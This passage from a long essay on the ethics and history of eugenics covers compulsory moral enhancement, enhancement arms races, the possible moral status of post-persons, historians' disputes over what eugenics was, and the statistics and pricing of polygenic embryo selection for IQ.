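This reply answers the charge about force, but only by adding a commitment to freedom that maximizing does not supply. A philosopher who holds both commitments can consistently oppose a sterilization law without first calculating its effects, which one who only maximizes could not do. The reply is weaker on prejudice. Even if society should fight racism instead of selecting children to suit it, a couple choosing an embryo now must choose for society as it is. The reply also doesn't protect the reputation of parents who decline, because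 their neighbours may leave them free to do so and still consider them selfish.

### Moral enhancement for people who don't want it

With the Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson, Savulescu went further and defended an enhancement that people perhaps should not be free to refuse. Their case for moral enhancement, made from 2008 onwards, can be put as follows:

1. It is easier to harm people than to benefit them by the same amount.
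2. Advances in technology, and in intelligence, put the power to do enormous harm into more and more hands. Human beings already have the means to wipe out life on Earth.
3. Human moral feelings evolved in small groups and are too weak for this situation, and moral education alone will probably not strengthen them enough.
4. Altruism and a sense of justice have some biological basis, so drugs or genetic changes might strengthen them.
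5. So scientists should look for such methods, and people should use them if they turn out to be safe and effective.

In 2008, Persson and Savulescu wrote that safe moral enhancement should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water", because the people who most need it are the least likely to want it. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they wrote less bluntly that moral enhancement "should be sought and applied".

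This argument is harder on people who decline than any other in the debate. Galton could tolerate a few who "refuse obedience" because they would not change the overall result, but Persson and Savulescu cannot, because a single person with an engineered virus might kill millions. If wicked people are the most likely to refuse, an official may also take any refusal as a sign of wickedness, even from someone who simply distrusts the drug.

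Harris was their most persistent critic. *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris 2010) argues that the only reliable methods of moral enhancement now or in the foreseeable future are upbringing, education, and technologies that improve thinking in general. Harris doubts that a treatment aimed at particular moral emotions would work. He also thinks that doing right is worth nothing unless people are free to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu later imagined a "God Machine" that would monitor everyone's thoughts and step in when somebody was about to decide on a terrible crime. In response, *Moral Blindness* (Harris 2016) asks whether anything can count as a moral enhancement if it denies people the choice of trying to be good.

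Persson and Savulescu answer that kind people are no less free than cruel ones. A person who cannot bring herself to torture a child has not lost any freedom worth having, and a drug that gave someone the same feelings need not make that person less free either. This is a good answer about people who have taken the drug, but it is less convincing about people who refuse and must take it anyway.

The policy also has a practical problem. If one refuser can cause a catastrophe, a programme that reaches 99% of the population may reduce the danger very little, because the missing 1% will include many of the people it was meant for. To work, it would need extremely thorough enforcement by officials who need the treatment as much as anyone. Since no such treatment exists, this objection counts more against the policy than against the research.

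The philosopher Thomas Douglas defended voluntary moral enhancement in *Moral Enhancement* (2008). Critics had complained that people who raise their own intelligence disadvantage everyone else, for instance in competing for jobs. Douglas answered that this complaint does not apply to people who give themselves better motives. Alfred Archer disagreed in *Moral enhancement and those left behind* (2016). He argued that as more people become morally enhanced, standards of praise and blame will rise, making it harder for the unenhanced to do anything praiseworthy or to avoid blame. For example, someone who gives 5% of their income to charity may seem generous now, but would seem stingy if everyone else gave a third.

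### How refusing becomes expensive

Archer's point about morals resembles one Buchanan made about skills in a 1996 article, *Choosing Who Will Be Disabled*. Buchanan argued that a disability is a mismatch between what a person can do and what their society demands. Dyslexia hardly matters where nobody reads. When a society comes to depend on writing, people with dyslexia become disabled, although nothing about them has changed and nobody set out to harm them. So when people choose an economy, they also partly choose who will be disabled in it.

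Buchanan compared this to choosing a card game. If a group plays bridge, the small children can't join in, but if it plays Go Fish, the adults get bored. He thought the children had a legitimate interest in being included, and the adults in a game that uses their abilities. Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, explains how Buchanan extended the comparison to a future in which enhanced people are the bridge players. They might exclude the unenhanced without contempt, just by organizing work and politics in ways that ordinary people can't keep up with.

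An example shows how this could put pressure on people who would rather decline. Two families each have a child applying for the same university place, which is worth 10. If the children are equally able, each has a 50% chance of getting it, so each family can expect 5. Enhancement costs 2 per child, and an enhanced child always beats an unenhanced one. If both children are enhanced, their chances are equal again.

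| | Second family declines | Second family enhances |
|---|---|---|
| **First family declines** | 5 each | First gets 0, second gets 8 |
| **First family enhances** | First gets 8, second gets 0 | 3 each |

The first family does better by enhancing, whatever the second family does. If the second declines, the first gets 8 by enhancing and 5 by declining. If the second enhances, the first gets 3 by enhancing and 0 by declining. The second family reasons the same way, so both enhance and get 3 each, although they would have had 5 each if both had declined. Nobody has forced them, but either family would get 0 by declining alone.

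The same thing happens at any cost below 5, which is half the value of the place. At a cost of 6, a lone enhancer would get only 4, so both families would do better not to enhance. This complicates Sandberg's reply to people who can't afford enhancement, which is that prices will fall. Falling prices help a family that wants to enhance, but they can make things worse for a family that wants to refuse. A family that dislikes enhancement enough to give up the 3 will still refuse, but it can now expect nothing instead of 5.

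Now suppose the enhancement also improves the child's health, and that this is worth 3 whoever gets the place. If both families enhance, each gets 5 − 2 + 3 = 6, which is more than the 5 each would get if neither did, so the race is no longer a waste. But a family that declines alone still gets 0. Enhancement can therefore be good for most people while the few who refuse lose everything they hoped to gain.

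The example has only one place to compete for, and it leaves out ways that enhancement could help the unenhanced. Enhanced scientists might discover medicines that everyone could use, and Buchanan himself stressed benefits of this kind. How well the example applies to real life depends on how much of what people want is positional, like a place at a particular university. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama and the environmental writer Bill McKibben thought a great deal of it was. *Enhancement and Civic Virtue* cites both for the worry that people would try to out-enhance one another in a kind of arms race.

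The journalist Ronald Bailey thought such fears largely illusory. In *The Case for Enhancing People*, published in The New Atlantis, he argued that people who don't want enhancement should let others go ahead "without hindrance", and that existing political institutions would let both groups live together in peace. Those institutions can stop one family from attacking another. But they don't help unenhanced applicants who get no university places unless they also change how the university awards them.

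Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, addresses refusal more directly than most writers do. He imagines a decent liberal state in which genetic enhancements are safe, affordable and entirely voluntary, and asks how a large underclass could still form. He thinks people who distrust government and big companies might refuse enhancements, just as many people refused COVID-19 vaccines despite good evidence that they were safe. Others might refuse because they think nature is kind, or because people tend to fear a loss more than they value an equal gain.

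There are at least two views of what a liberal state would owe these people. One familiar view is that people should bear the consequences of their own choices, so adults who decline would have no claim to compensation, but their children would, because they did not choose. Another is that the point of equality is that nobody should have to live as an inferior. This view is much better for adults who refuse, because it matters much less why a person is unenhanced. Bognar makes their refusal look irrational by stipulating that the enhancements are "unquestionably beneficial". The stipulation is useful for his question but, like Bernal's forecast, leaves out anyone with a good reason to refuse.

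### Could enhanced people count for more?

A family that loses a university place still has the same rights as everyone else. Some philosophers have asked whether even that would last. Their worry can be laid out in six steps:

1. Beings differ in moral status. A rock has none, a sheep has some and a person has more.
2. These differences depend on mental capacities.
3. Technology might one day raise some people's mental capacities as far above ours as ours are above a sheep's.
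4. So those people might have a higher moral status than ours.
5. It can be permissible to sacrifice beings of lower status for beings of higher status, as when scientists experiment on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases.
6. So it might become permissible to sacrifice unenhanced people for enhanced ones.

McMahan explores the fourth step with numbers. Suppose everyone agreed that killing one innocent person is permissible only if there is no other way to save about a thousand others from murder. He finds it plausible that saving 900 "supra-persons" might be enough to justify killing one ordinary person. To justify killing one supra-person, one might have to save 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people. He doesn't recommend any of this, and he admits that his speculations "prove nothing". He is mainly interested in what such cases imply about the status of animals and of people with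 severe cognitive disabilities.

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, is more alarmed. He once defended liberal eugenics and accepts moderate enhancement, but he thinks radical enhancement could create "post-persons" with a higher moral status. He argues that rocks, animals and persons already form three levels and practical reasoning has no upper limit, so it would be surprising if ours were the top level. We might not be able to understand what put post-persons above us, but he thinks we should defer to them if they are sincere, as weak students of mathematics defer to strong ones.

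Emergencies in which someone must die to save many others are rare. Agar worries more about what he calls "supreme opportunities", in which post-persons could gain some great benefit by sacrificing ordinary people. Since post-persons would descend from us, we might make ideal subjects for their medical experiments. He assumes they would behave perfectly and treat us exactly as we deserved, so we could complain only about the people who had decided to create them, not about the experiments. He concludes that nobody should take the risk of creating post-persons.

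Agar's evidence is thin, as he partly admits, because he generalizes from only three levels. His advice to defer is also risky for the people it would affect most, who would have to accept a judgement they could not check, made by people who stood to gain from it. Sincerity would not be enough of a safeguard, since the officials who sterilized Carrie Buck were probably sincere.

Buchanan rejects the fourth step because he thinks being a person is a threshold. Anyone who can reason about how to act, hold others to account and answer to them in turn has passed it. On this view, enhancement would make someone better at these things without raising their status above anyone else's. People already differ a good deal in how well they reason, and we do not rank their rights accordingly.

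Agar replies that there might be further thresholds higher up, just as a language school has introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that more of the same abilities would not be enough to cross one, but thinks enhancement might produce new abilities, such as directly experiencing other people's mental states. He calls the idea that the only important threshold lies just below us "too congenial to be true". Buchanan's case is still stronger, because nobody has explained why a new ability of this kind would make it permissible to sacrifice people who lack it.

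But equal status may not fully protect the unenhanced. *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* (Douglas, 2012) discusses David DeGrazia's view that all sentient beings have the same status but some have stronger interests. On that view, one should normally save a human before a dog, because the human has more to lose. If enhanced people had richer lives and lived for centuries, they might have more to lose than unenhanced people, and a doctor with one dose of a drug might have a reason to treat them first.

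In 2005, Bostrom responded to critics who said posthumans would threaten human dignity by arguing that human and posthuman dignity are compatible. Western societies had extended full moral standing to groups they once excluded, without taking it away from those who already had it, and he thought they could do the same for posthumans. That precedent is hopeful, but it involved people already in power admitting others, while the unenhanced might have to rely on the generosity of people more powerful than themselves. Gurcan, who defends genetic choice within limits, notes in *Moral equality and reprogenetic autonomy in the genomic era* that the people who lose equal rights may be those whose parents could not afford enhancement or chose against it.

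In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) accepts that post-persons are possible but says that creating them need not be wrong. Agar had argued that we would be worse off with them around, as monkeys are worse off because of us. Douglas answers that the comparison fails because people often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. He adds that post-persons might owe us full compensation for any harm.

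Douglas also argues that even uncompensated harm might be worth it. He imagines a world with animals but no people, and an observer who can decide whether to create people. Creating them would make the animals' lives worse, but it wouldn't obviously be wrong, because people can have such rich lives. Perhaps the rich lives of post-persons would outweigh the harm to us in the same way. This is a respectable argument about value, but it should worry anyone who means to stay unenhanced, because the benefits go to one group and the uncompensated harm to another. *From Chance to Choice* identifies that same division as what was most wrong with eugenics.

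Gray reverses the ranking. He thinks moral status depends on vulnerability, and that radically enhanced people would be much less vulnerable than we are because they might use brain implants to control their moods directly and could make pain milder. Their status would therefore be lower than ours, and we would take priority. The reversal is clever, but some people would still count for less than others. It also seems to imply that an unusually calm and tough person today matters less than a nervous one, which few people would accept.

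Courts already limit the freedom of some people with intellectual disabilities to sign contracts or manage their own money, and they justify this as protection. In a 2009 essay subtitled *Do Civil Liberties Presuppose Roughly Equal Mental Ability?*, Daniel Wikler asked whether enhanced people could justify treating the rest of us in the same way. The question arises even if enhancement creates no new kind of moral status.

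The law requires only that people be competent enough, and what counts as enough depends on how complicated life is. Ordinary adults meet that standard now, and would not fail it just because their neighbours became cleverer. But if enhanced people designed mortgages, pensions and medical consent forms for one another, most unenhanced adults might be unable to manage them, and a well-meaning court might appoint someone to do it for them. The enhanced could avoid this by keeping a simpler set of contracts and forms in use, but they would have to accept the cost and inconvenience for the sake of people who, in some cases, had turned down the enhancement.

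## 1963 to 2026: How historians disagree about what eugenics was and whether it ended

Both sides in the philosophers' debate used eugenics as a warning, but historians have never agreed on what it is a warning against. For a time, few historians were interested in it. Mark Haller, who published a history of American eugenics in 1963, later said it had felt like writing about phrenology or witchcraft. Diane Paul (2016), in *Reflections on the Historiography of American Eugenics*, notes that librarians using the Dewey Decimal system classed eugenics with biology, near genetics, in 1911, but after the war put the few new books on it under history or the social sciences.

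Interest in the history of eugenics revived when old arguments about heredity returned. Nuclear tests made people afraid of mutations, molecular biologists began to talk about redesigning genes, and in 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen attributed the gap between black and white Americans' IQ scores largely to heredity. Historians have had such arguments in mind ever since, and Paul thinks this is partly why they disagree so much. They want to be useful to policymakers, who prefer a simple story, but they keep finding complications in the archives.

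### Is coercion essential to eugenics?

Historians of the 1960s and 1970s mostly equated eugenics with state policy, especially sterilization laws and American limits on immigration. Daniel Kevles covered a longer history in *In the Name of Eugenics* (1985). The eugenicists he called "mainline", who were strongest from about 1900 to 1930, ranked people by class and race. From the 1930s, "reform" eugenicists such as Julian Huxley rejected much of that science and prejudice but still wanted to improve human heredity. From the 1960s, a "new eugenics" seemed possible, which couples would practise by choice, using prenatal tests and perhaps one day genetic engineering.

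Kevles did not mean "new eugenics" as an insult, and neither did the scientists who first used such language. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer wrote in 1969 that the old eugenics could only multiply the best of the existing genes, while a new one could in principle raise everyone to "the highest genetic level". *Genetic Engineering and Eugenics* (Paul 2001) places Sinsheimer in the tradition of Haldane and Muller. Under Sinsheimer's plan, scientists would try to improve the people whom earlier eugenicists had tried to stop from having children.

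Kevles's first two periods differ mainly in their science and their prejudices, while the third also differs in who makes the decision. If eugenics requires coercion, the third period does not count as eugenics.

Paul uses the case of Paul Popenoe, an American eugenicist who endorsed the Nazi sterilization law, to show how much depends on this. In 1930 Popenoe opened an institute in Los Angeles that offered premarital medical examinations and advice to couples. Haller and another early historian, Kenneth Ludmerer, thought he had moved on from eugenics. More recent historians, including Wendy Kline and Alexandra Minna Stern, think he was continuing it in a form that suited post-war America. The recent historians had new evidence, but they also used the word differently. Earlier historians thought that counselling which was neither racist nor coercive "could not, by definition, be a form of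 eugenics".

The same applies to what couples do now. Three definitions in common use give different answers about the same cases:

| What counts as eugenics | Virginia sterilizes Carrie Buck | Popenoe counsels couples | A couple chooses an embryo without a disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| State force to stop "unfit" people having children | Yes | No | No |
| Any attempt to improve a population's heredity | Yes | Yes | Only if someone has that aim |
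| Any attempt to influence the genes of future people | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Defenders and critics of eugenics both like the broadest definition. In *Looking into the shadow* (2018), the bioethicist Giulia Cavaliere quotes a version of it from the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly, who uses it to defend eugenics. The argument is that if choosing a healthy embryo is eugenics, then eugenics cannot be all bad. The online essay *Most people endorse some form of eugenics* uses the definition the same way in its title. A critic can start from the same definition and use the word's terrible reputation to discredit the embryo test.

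The middle definition is closest to Galton's. It rightly doesn't require force, since he expected to rely mainly on social pressure. It also doesn't make eugenicists of a couple who simply want a healthy child. But it depends on people's aims, which can be hard to establish. Scientific American's *Is Individuality the Savior of Eugenics?* describes Project Prevention, a private American organisation founded in 1997 that pays poor and drug-addicted women to be sterilized. Under this definition, the programme isn't eugenics if its supporters mainly want to spare children from drug exposure in the womb, but it is if they also think such women have bad genes, even though a woman who needs the money faces the same offer either way.

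### Did eugenics end in 1945?

Until the 1980s most historians thought that eugenics had declined in the 1930s and that its association with the Nazis had ended it. Donald Pickens wrote in 1968 that the Depression and the rise of genetics marked its decline as an organized movement. These historians relied mostly on the writings of leading scientists and other prominent people, many of whom did lose interest in eugenics.

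Hospital records and statutes suggest later dates. Most countries that had sterilization laws passed them in the 1930s or later. The Depression seems to have encouraged these laws, since sterilizing people looked cheaper than keeping them in institutions. Japan passed its Eugenic Protection Law in 1948 and kept it until 1996. Doctors sterilized about 25,000 people under it, about 16,500 of them without consent. In 1953 the government told officials they could use restraint, anaesthetics or deception on people who refused.

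Eugenic laws remained in force after the war. It is harder to say whether the movement survived in medicine and family life, and the scholars who think it did rely on different evidence.

Stern's *Eugenic Nation* (2005) covers California's hospitals and eugenicists such as Popenoe. In 2007 she found microfilm in a Sacramento state office containing nearly 20,000 sterilization recommendations, dated from 1919 to 1952. She also wrote about women of Mexican origin who sued over sterilizations at a Los Angeles public hospital in the early 1970s. Some had signed English consent forms while in labour. A judge ruled against them in 1978 and blamed a breakdown in communication. Not everyone would call this eugenics, because fears about population growth and welfare costs probably mattered more at the hospital than theories of heredity did. But the women had no better chance to refuse than patients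 in the old institutions.

The sociologist Troy Duster wrote *Backdoor to Eugenics* (1990) about genetic screening. In the early 1970s several American states required tests for sickle-cell disease, which in the United States mostly affects black people. Employers and insurers sometimes treated healthy carriers as if they were ill. Duster feared that screening and treatment could lead to eugenic results even if nobody planned them.

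The historian Nathaniel Comfort studied the papers and recollections of American medical geneticists for *The Science of Human Perfection* (2012) and found that many of them wanted both to relieve suffering and to improve the species. He thinks these wishes are hard to separate. *Eugenics, Voluntary and Otherwise*, a review of the book in First Things, quotes him as saying that the "eugenic impulse" appears wherever a "humanitarian desire for happiness and social betterment" meets an emphasis on heredity. This describes the geneticists well, but an impulse so general could hardly have ended in 1945 or at any other time.

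The philosopher Robert Wilson worked with people Alberta had sterilized and helped record their stories. One survivor, Leilani Muir, was 14 when surgeons sterilized her in 1959 and told her they were removing her appendix. She sued the province, and in 1996 a judge awarded her about 740,000 Canadian dollars. Wilson (2020) argues in *Eugenics, Disability, and Bioethics* that eugenic thinking persists in bioethics, for instance in debates about whether people with severe cognitive disabilities count fully as persons. Survivors know best how such judgements feel, and their testimony is strong evidence about Alberta's institutions, but it can't settle what a philosopher means by an argument about moral status.

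The case that eugenics continued is therefore very strong for sterilization and fairly strong for people like Popenoe, who pursued the same aims in new work. It is weaker for prenatal testing, because most of the evidence concerns effects or shared assumptions, and the people who offer and use the tests often have reasons quite different from those of eugenicists.

### Whose movement was it?

Popular histories of eugenics are mostly about Nazis and American racists. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on eugenics around the world, Levine and Bashford (2010) argue that eugenics was probably as strongly connected with the left as with the Nazis. Socialists and liberals liked the idea of applying science to social problems.

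The Nordic countries are the clearest example. Denmark passed Europe's first national sterilization law in 1929. Karl Kristian Steincke, a Social Democrat who helped build the Danish welfare state, was one of its main champions. He argued that society could treat "inferior" people with every care and kindness and ask only that they not have children. Galton had imagined nearly the same bargain in 1873, but Steincke offered it as part of a generous welfare programme. *Eugenics and the Welfare State* (1996), a collection edited by Gunnar Broberg and Nils Roll-Hansen, made the Nordic sterilization laws much better known outside the region. A government that promises to support everyone has a financial reason to care who will need support, although many welfare states never passed such a law.

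Other socialists wanted similar results without officials enforcing them. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, dismissed eugenics as the meddling of a "scientific priestcraft". But he predicted in 1890 that once wealth was equal, women would choose husbands for their minds and morals. He expected that diseased or weak-minded men would usually stay single. In the Soviet Union, a 1926 code barred marriages between mentally ill people, but many Russian eugenicists opposed sterilization, and some thought mental illness was linked to creativity.

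Feminists were divided too. Nellie McClung and Emily Murphy, who fought for women's rights in Canada, also campaigned for Alberta's sterilization law. In India, some of the strongest support for eugenics came from nationalist feminists, who saw it as part of the case for birth control. Margaret Sanger and other American campaigners for contraception gained scientific respectability by allying with eugenicists. Some of these campaigners, who wanted women to be able to refuse pregnancies, also supported policies that took that decision away from other women.

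In Latin America eugenics often looked like public health. Nancy Leys Stepan's *"The Hour of Eugenics"* (1991), on Brazil, Argentina and Mexico, explains that many doctors there believed traits acquired during life could be inherited. If they were right, treating syphilis, discouraging drinking and caring for mothers and babies would improve heredity as well as health. At a conference in Havana in 1927, Latin American delegates resisted a code under which governments would have classified people by their eugenic quality. The Mexican state of Veracruz did pass a sterilization law, but medical certificates for marriage were more typical of the region. A person who refused the medical examination might be unable to marry legally but could still have children.

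A history drawn only from Britain, the United States and Germany leaves most of this out. It makes eugenics look like a theory about genes that led either to sterilization or to a failed bill in Parliament, and it suggests that the left mainly opposed it. It also gives readers a poor idea of what to look out for, because eugenic programmes elsewhere relied on examinations, advice and payments, which someone looking only for sterilization laws would miss.

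But the wider history also includes harsh policies. Swiss authorities took many children from their families, and Australian officials removed children of mixed descent from Aboriginal families in the hope of "breeding out the colour". Levine and Bashford find that supporters of all these programmes thought some human lives were worth more than others.

### What exactly was wrong with it?

Cavaliere finds that people tend to choose the fault of eugenics that suits their argument. Defenders of reproductive technology usually say the great wrong was coercion, which modern clinics avoid. Critics usually say it was contempt for disabled people, or the wish for perfection, which they think clinics have kept. Both sides often cite the Nazis. Paul gives the example of Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor who planned to clone a human being and argued against regulation by pointing out that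 the Auschwitz doctor Josef Mengele had been a "government doctor".

Buchanan, Brock, Daniels and Wikler were more systematic in *From Chance to Choice*. The main candidates can be tested on two imaginary cases. In one, a couple pays a clinic to find which of their embryos has the highest predicted intelligence. In the other, a healthy adult takes a drug to improve her memory.

The objection to coercion applies to what Virginia did to Carrie Buck, but not to the couple or the adult. Most people consider coercion the clearest wrong, though not everyone does. In *Defending eugenics* (2018), Anomaly calls the evidence in *Buck v. Bell* flimsy but its moral foundations "defensible". In his view, a state may sterilize people who can't make competent choices if the operation is safe and either benefits them or prevents them from having children likely to impose significant harm on others. The trouble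 with this is that officials decide who is incompetent, and in Alberta and Virginia they were often wrong.

Bad science can't have been the main wrong of eugenics, because sterilizing Carrie Buck against her will would have been an injustice even if she had really had a hereditary disability. It was certainly a fault, since eugenicists treated poverty and crime as if people simply inherited them. A clinic that exaggerated its predictions would share that fault.

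Eugenicists also judged everyone by one standard of worth, usually their own. A couple who choose an embryo by their own values don't impose those values on other families. But if nearly every couple ranks embryos by the same predicted score, a single standard can return without anyone imposing it. This objection doesn't apply to the adult with the memory drug unless people start to think less of those who don't take it.

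Another objection is that eugenicists changed which people were born instead of helping anyone who already existed. This objection applies to the clinic, which also selects among possible people, but not to the drug, which helps an actual person. Taken strictly, it would also condemn a couple who choose an embryo without a fatal childhood disease, and few people would accept that conclusion.

Statism, the idea that citizens exist to serve the nation, does not apply to either case. The four philosophers did not think a social aim was wrong in itself, since vaccination has one too. Cavaliere (2019) agrees in *The problem with reproductive freedom*, and adds that private choices about children affect other people once enough couples make them, so a private decision is not necessarily harmless.

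The four thought the remaining fault, unfairness, was the deepest. Voluntary enhancement could be wrong for this reason even if every clinic were honest and nobody were forced. If enhanced people took the best jobs and everyone else became poorer, the burdens would again fall on people outside the programme. The objection would mostly disappear if everyone shared the gains, including those who declined enhancement.

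Unfairness can't be all that was wrong with eugenics either. A government that sterilized rich and poor people by lottery would spread the burden fairly and still do something terrible. Eugenics had at least two serious faults, force and unfairness, and removing the force does not fix the unfairness. *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, an online essay by a supporter of genetic selection, proposes several safeguards at once, including tolerance for different ideas of a good life and distrust of state interference in reproduction, which suggests its author accepts that a single safeguard is not enough.

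### What institutions have apologized for

Government apologies for eugenics have mostly been for its use of force. In 1999 Sweden began paying people it had sterilized, and in 2002 Virginia's governor apologized. In July 2024 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the Eugenic Protection Law had been unconstitutional, and parliament then voted to pay surviving victims of forced sterilization 15 million yen each. In an essay for doctors, Lazarus (2026) points out that *Buck v. Bell* still stands in the United States, and that the people behind such laws spoke of stewardship and prudence, not hatred.

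Most universities and learned societies had not sterilized anyone, so they had to decide what to apologize for. University College London had accepted Galton's money and housed his chair of eugenics. In 2018 journalists revealed that private conferences on intelligence and eugenics had been held on its premises. The university set up an inquiry, which reported in 2020. Some members refused to sign the report because they thought it did not go far enough. That year the university removed the names of Galton and Karl Pearson from its buildings, and in January 2021 it apologized for its part in developing and promoting eugenics.

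In a 1999 statement, the American Society of Human Genetics condemned attempts to use genetic information "to restrict reproductive freedom". Paul noticed that the same statement approved of laws against marriage between cousins, apparently because the society did not think of these as eugenics. The 1999 statement was about what governments should not do, but in January 2023 the society also held scientists responsible for ideas they had promoted or failed to challenge. It published a study of its own past and apologized for the part some of its early leaders had played in the eugenics movement, and for its silence when others misused genetics.

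### Susan Levin's case against the transhumanists

The philosopher Susan Levin argues that transhumanists distance themselves from the Nazis, which is easy, but pay too little attention to the ideas they share with British and American eugenicists. In her view, these shared ideas go well beyond a wish for healthy children. Both groups want to replace natural selection with human planning, increase intelligence and cooperation, and reduce traits they consider antisocial. Both also compare their plans to public health measures and often justify them by the benefit to society.

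Levin notes that the eugenicist Frederick Osborn called greater physical and mental perfection the "birthright of every human being", and that Bostrom has called a vastly better existence "the birth right of every creature". She also sets Holmes's comparison with vaccination beside Persson and Savulescu's with fluoride. Her main claim is that transhumanists cannot rely on their promise of free choice, because their other beliefs push towards an obligation to enhance. She does not say the two movements are identical.

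There are good replies to parts of this. Transhumanists have discussed more than the Nazis. Bostrom's FAQ also condemned the older eugenic programmes. In *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* (2021), Savulescu and Sarah Munday list American and Scandinavian abuses alongside German ones. They name two evils: the suggestion that less healthy people's lives have less value, and compulsion. *Can 'eugenics' be defended?* (2021), whose authors include Agar and Peter Singer, answers a similar complaint from Wilson by saying that defenders of enhancement nearly always specify which parts of eugenics they reject.

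Levin's choice of authors also makes the two groups look more alike. Her eugenicists include Muller, Haldane and Huxley, who imagined a better species, and she says less about the superintendents and legislators who ran the sterilization programmes. So she shows most clearly that transhumanists resemble the visionaries among the eugenicists. On the modern side she relies heavily on Savulescu, Persson and Harris, who are academic philosophers and do not speak for the transhumanist organisations. Sandberg's defence of a right to refuse enhancement is hard to fit into her account. Many of the ideas she lists are also common among people with no interest in eugenics, such as teachers who hope to make children cleverer and less aggressive.

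But these replies don't answer the part of her argument that concerns people who decline. In 2005 Savulescu wrote that parents who fail to improve their children's capacities harm them, just as they would by giving them a poison that stunted those capacities. Liberals usually follow John Stuart Mill in thinking that the state may restrict someone's freedom "to prevent harm to others", which would include stopping parents from poisoning a child. If Savulescu's comparison were right, liberal principles would also give the state a reason to overrule parents who refused a safe enhancement.

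Savulescu does not draw that conclusion, and he defends parents' freedom to choose badly. He could say that forcing a medical procedure on a family is a serious harm. But he can't easily keep the comparison with poison and still defend a strong right to refuse. A transhumanist who wants to protect people who decline would do better to drop the comparison and say that a child without an enhancement has missed a benefit. Parents often deny their children possible benefits, and the law rarely interferes.

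## 2014 to 2026: Embryo selection and brain implants reach the market alongside AI

Couples going through IVF can now act on Savulescu's principle if they can afford it. Genomic Prediction, an American company, began selling polygenic screening of embryos in 2019. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was an early investor, as D'Agostino (2026) reports in *Optimized Offspring*. Other companies have since gone further by predicting each embryo's IQ.

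### From IVF to a ranked list

Embryo selection begins with ordinary IVF. A woman takes hormones so that several eggs ripen at once. A doctor collects them, and a laboratory fertilizes them and grows the embryos for five to seven days. Staff then take a few cells from each embryo's outer layer, which would become the placenta, and freeze the embryos while a company analyses the DNA. For each trait, the company adds up the small effects of thousands or millions of genetic variants to give every embryo a polygenic score. The parents decide which embryo a doctor will transfer to the womb.

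Parents using embryo selection can choose only among the combinations of their own genes that chance has produced, because nobody edits the DNA. If they decline screening, the clinic usually picks the embryo that looks healthiest under a microscope. The fair comparison for any benefit a screening company promises is therefore an average embryo from the same couple.

The first companies mostly limited themselves to predicting disease. Genomic Prediction gave up on IQ prediction after a public controversy, according to the French magazine Socialter's article *Génétique*. But couples could have their raw data sent elsewhere. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, the New York startup Nucleus Genomics began using data from Genomic Prediction's tests in June 2025 to predict height, IQ and handedness. Herasight launched its own IQ predictor a few weeks later.

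In the United States, one cycle of IVF starts at around $15,000. Orchid Health charges another $2,500 for each embryo it screens. Herasight charges $15,000 for a few embryos and $50,000 for about a hundred, according to Socialter. Nucleus charges about $6,000 for up to 20 embryos, or about $40,000 for a plan that includes IVF.

### What a score is worth

The average gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo is

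expected gain = E(n) × σ × √(R² / 2)

E(n) is the expected highest value among n random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten draws. σ is the trait's standard deviation, which is 15 points for IQ, and R² is the share of the population's variation that the score predicts. The 2 appears because siblings share about half of the genetic variance, so embryos differ only in the other half.

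With ten embryos and an R² of 0.10, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × 0.224, or about 5 IQ points. Other values give these results:

| Embryos | R² = 0.05 | R² = 0.10 | R² = 0.20 | R² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 14.0 |

Each extra embryo adds less than the one before, so going from 10 to 20 raises the gain by only about a fifth. The formula also assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a child, but many transfers fail, and the couple must then use a lower-ranked embryo.

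In a 2014 article, Bostrom and Carl Shulman estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points. They assumed that scientists would by then know far more about the genetics of intelligence. Their figure corresponds to a genetic score that explains half the variation in intelligence (an R² of 0.5). The writer Gwern Branwen extended their work in *Embryo selection* and found that the best score available in 2016 would add only about 3 points. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues put the average gain at about 2.5. They also studied large families with grown children, and in most of them the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest.

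Scores have improved since then. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), a study led by Herasight's Tobias Wolfram, tested a new score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British research database, and on 736 pairs of American children. Siblings are the right comparison because a score can seem to predict intelligence across a population partly by picking out children of richer or better-educated parents, which doesn't help in choosing between two embryos with the same parents. The new score kept about 88% of its predictive strength when siblings were compared.

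*Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, which appears to be an earlier version of the same work, gives a correlation of about 0.45 between the predictor and underlying ability, after correcting for the unreliability of short IQ tests. Squared, that is an R² of about 0.20. A Herasight scientist has said customers could gain up to 9 points, about what the formula gives for 20 embryos.

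Other research is less encouraging. In a British twin study, scores for cognitive traits lost about half their predictive power between siblings, according to a post by RiotIQ, an intelligence-testing company. Herasight's study used a different score, which may explain some of the difference in results. The geneticist Sasha Gusev estimates in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that choosing among ten embryos could add at most about 6 points. Herasight's result is the better guide to its own score, but Herasight both sells the score and ran the study, so an independent test would be very useful.

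### The 14-point claim

In September 2026 Nucleus presented a set of models called Vitruvian. Nucleus founder Kian Sadeghi said the models could "optimize" an embryo's DNA by up to 14 IQ points. In November, InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026) restated the claim in its headline as a child with 14 more points.

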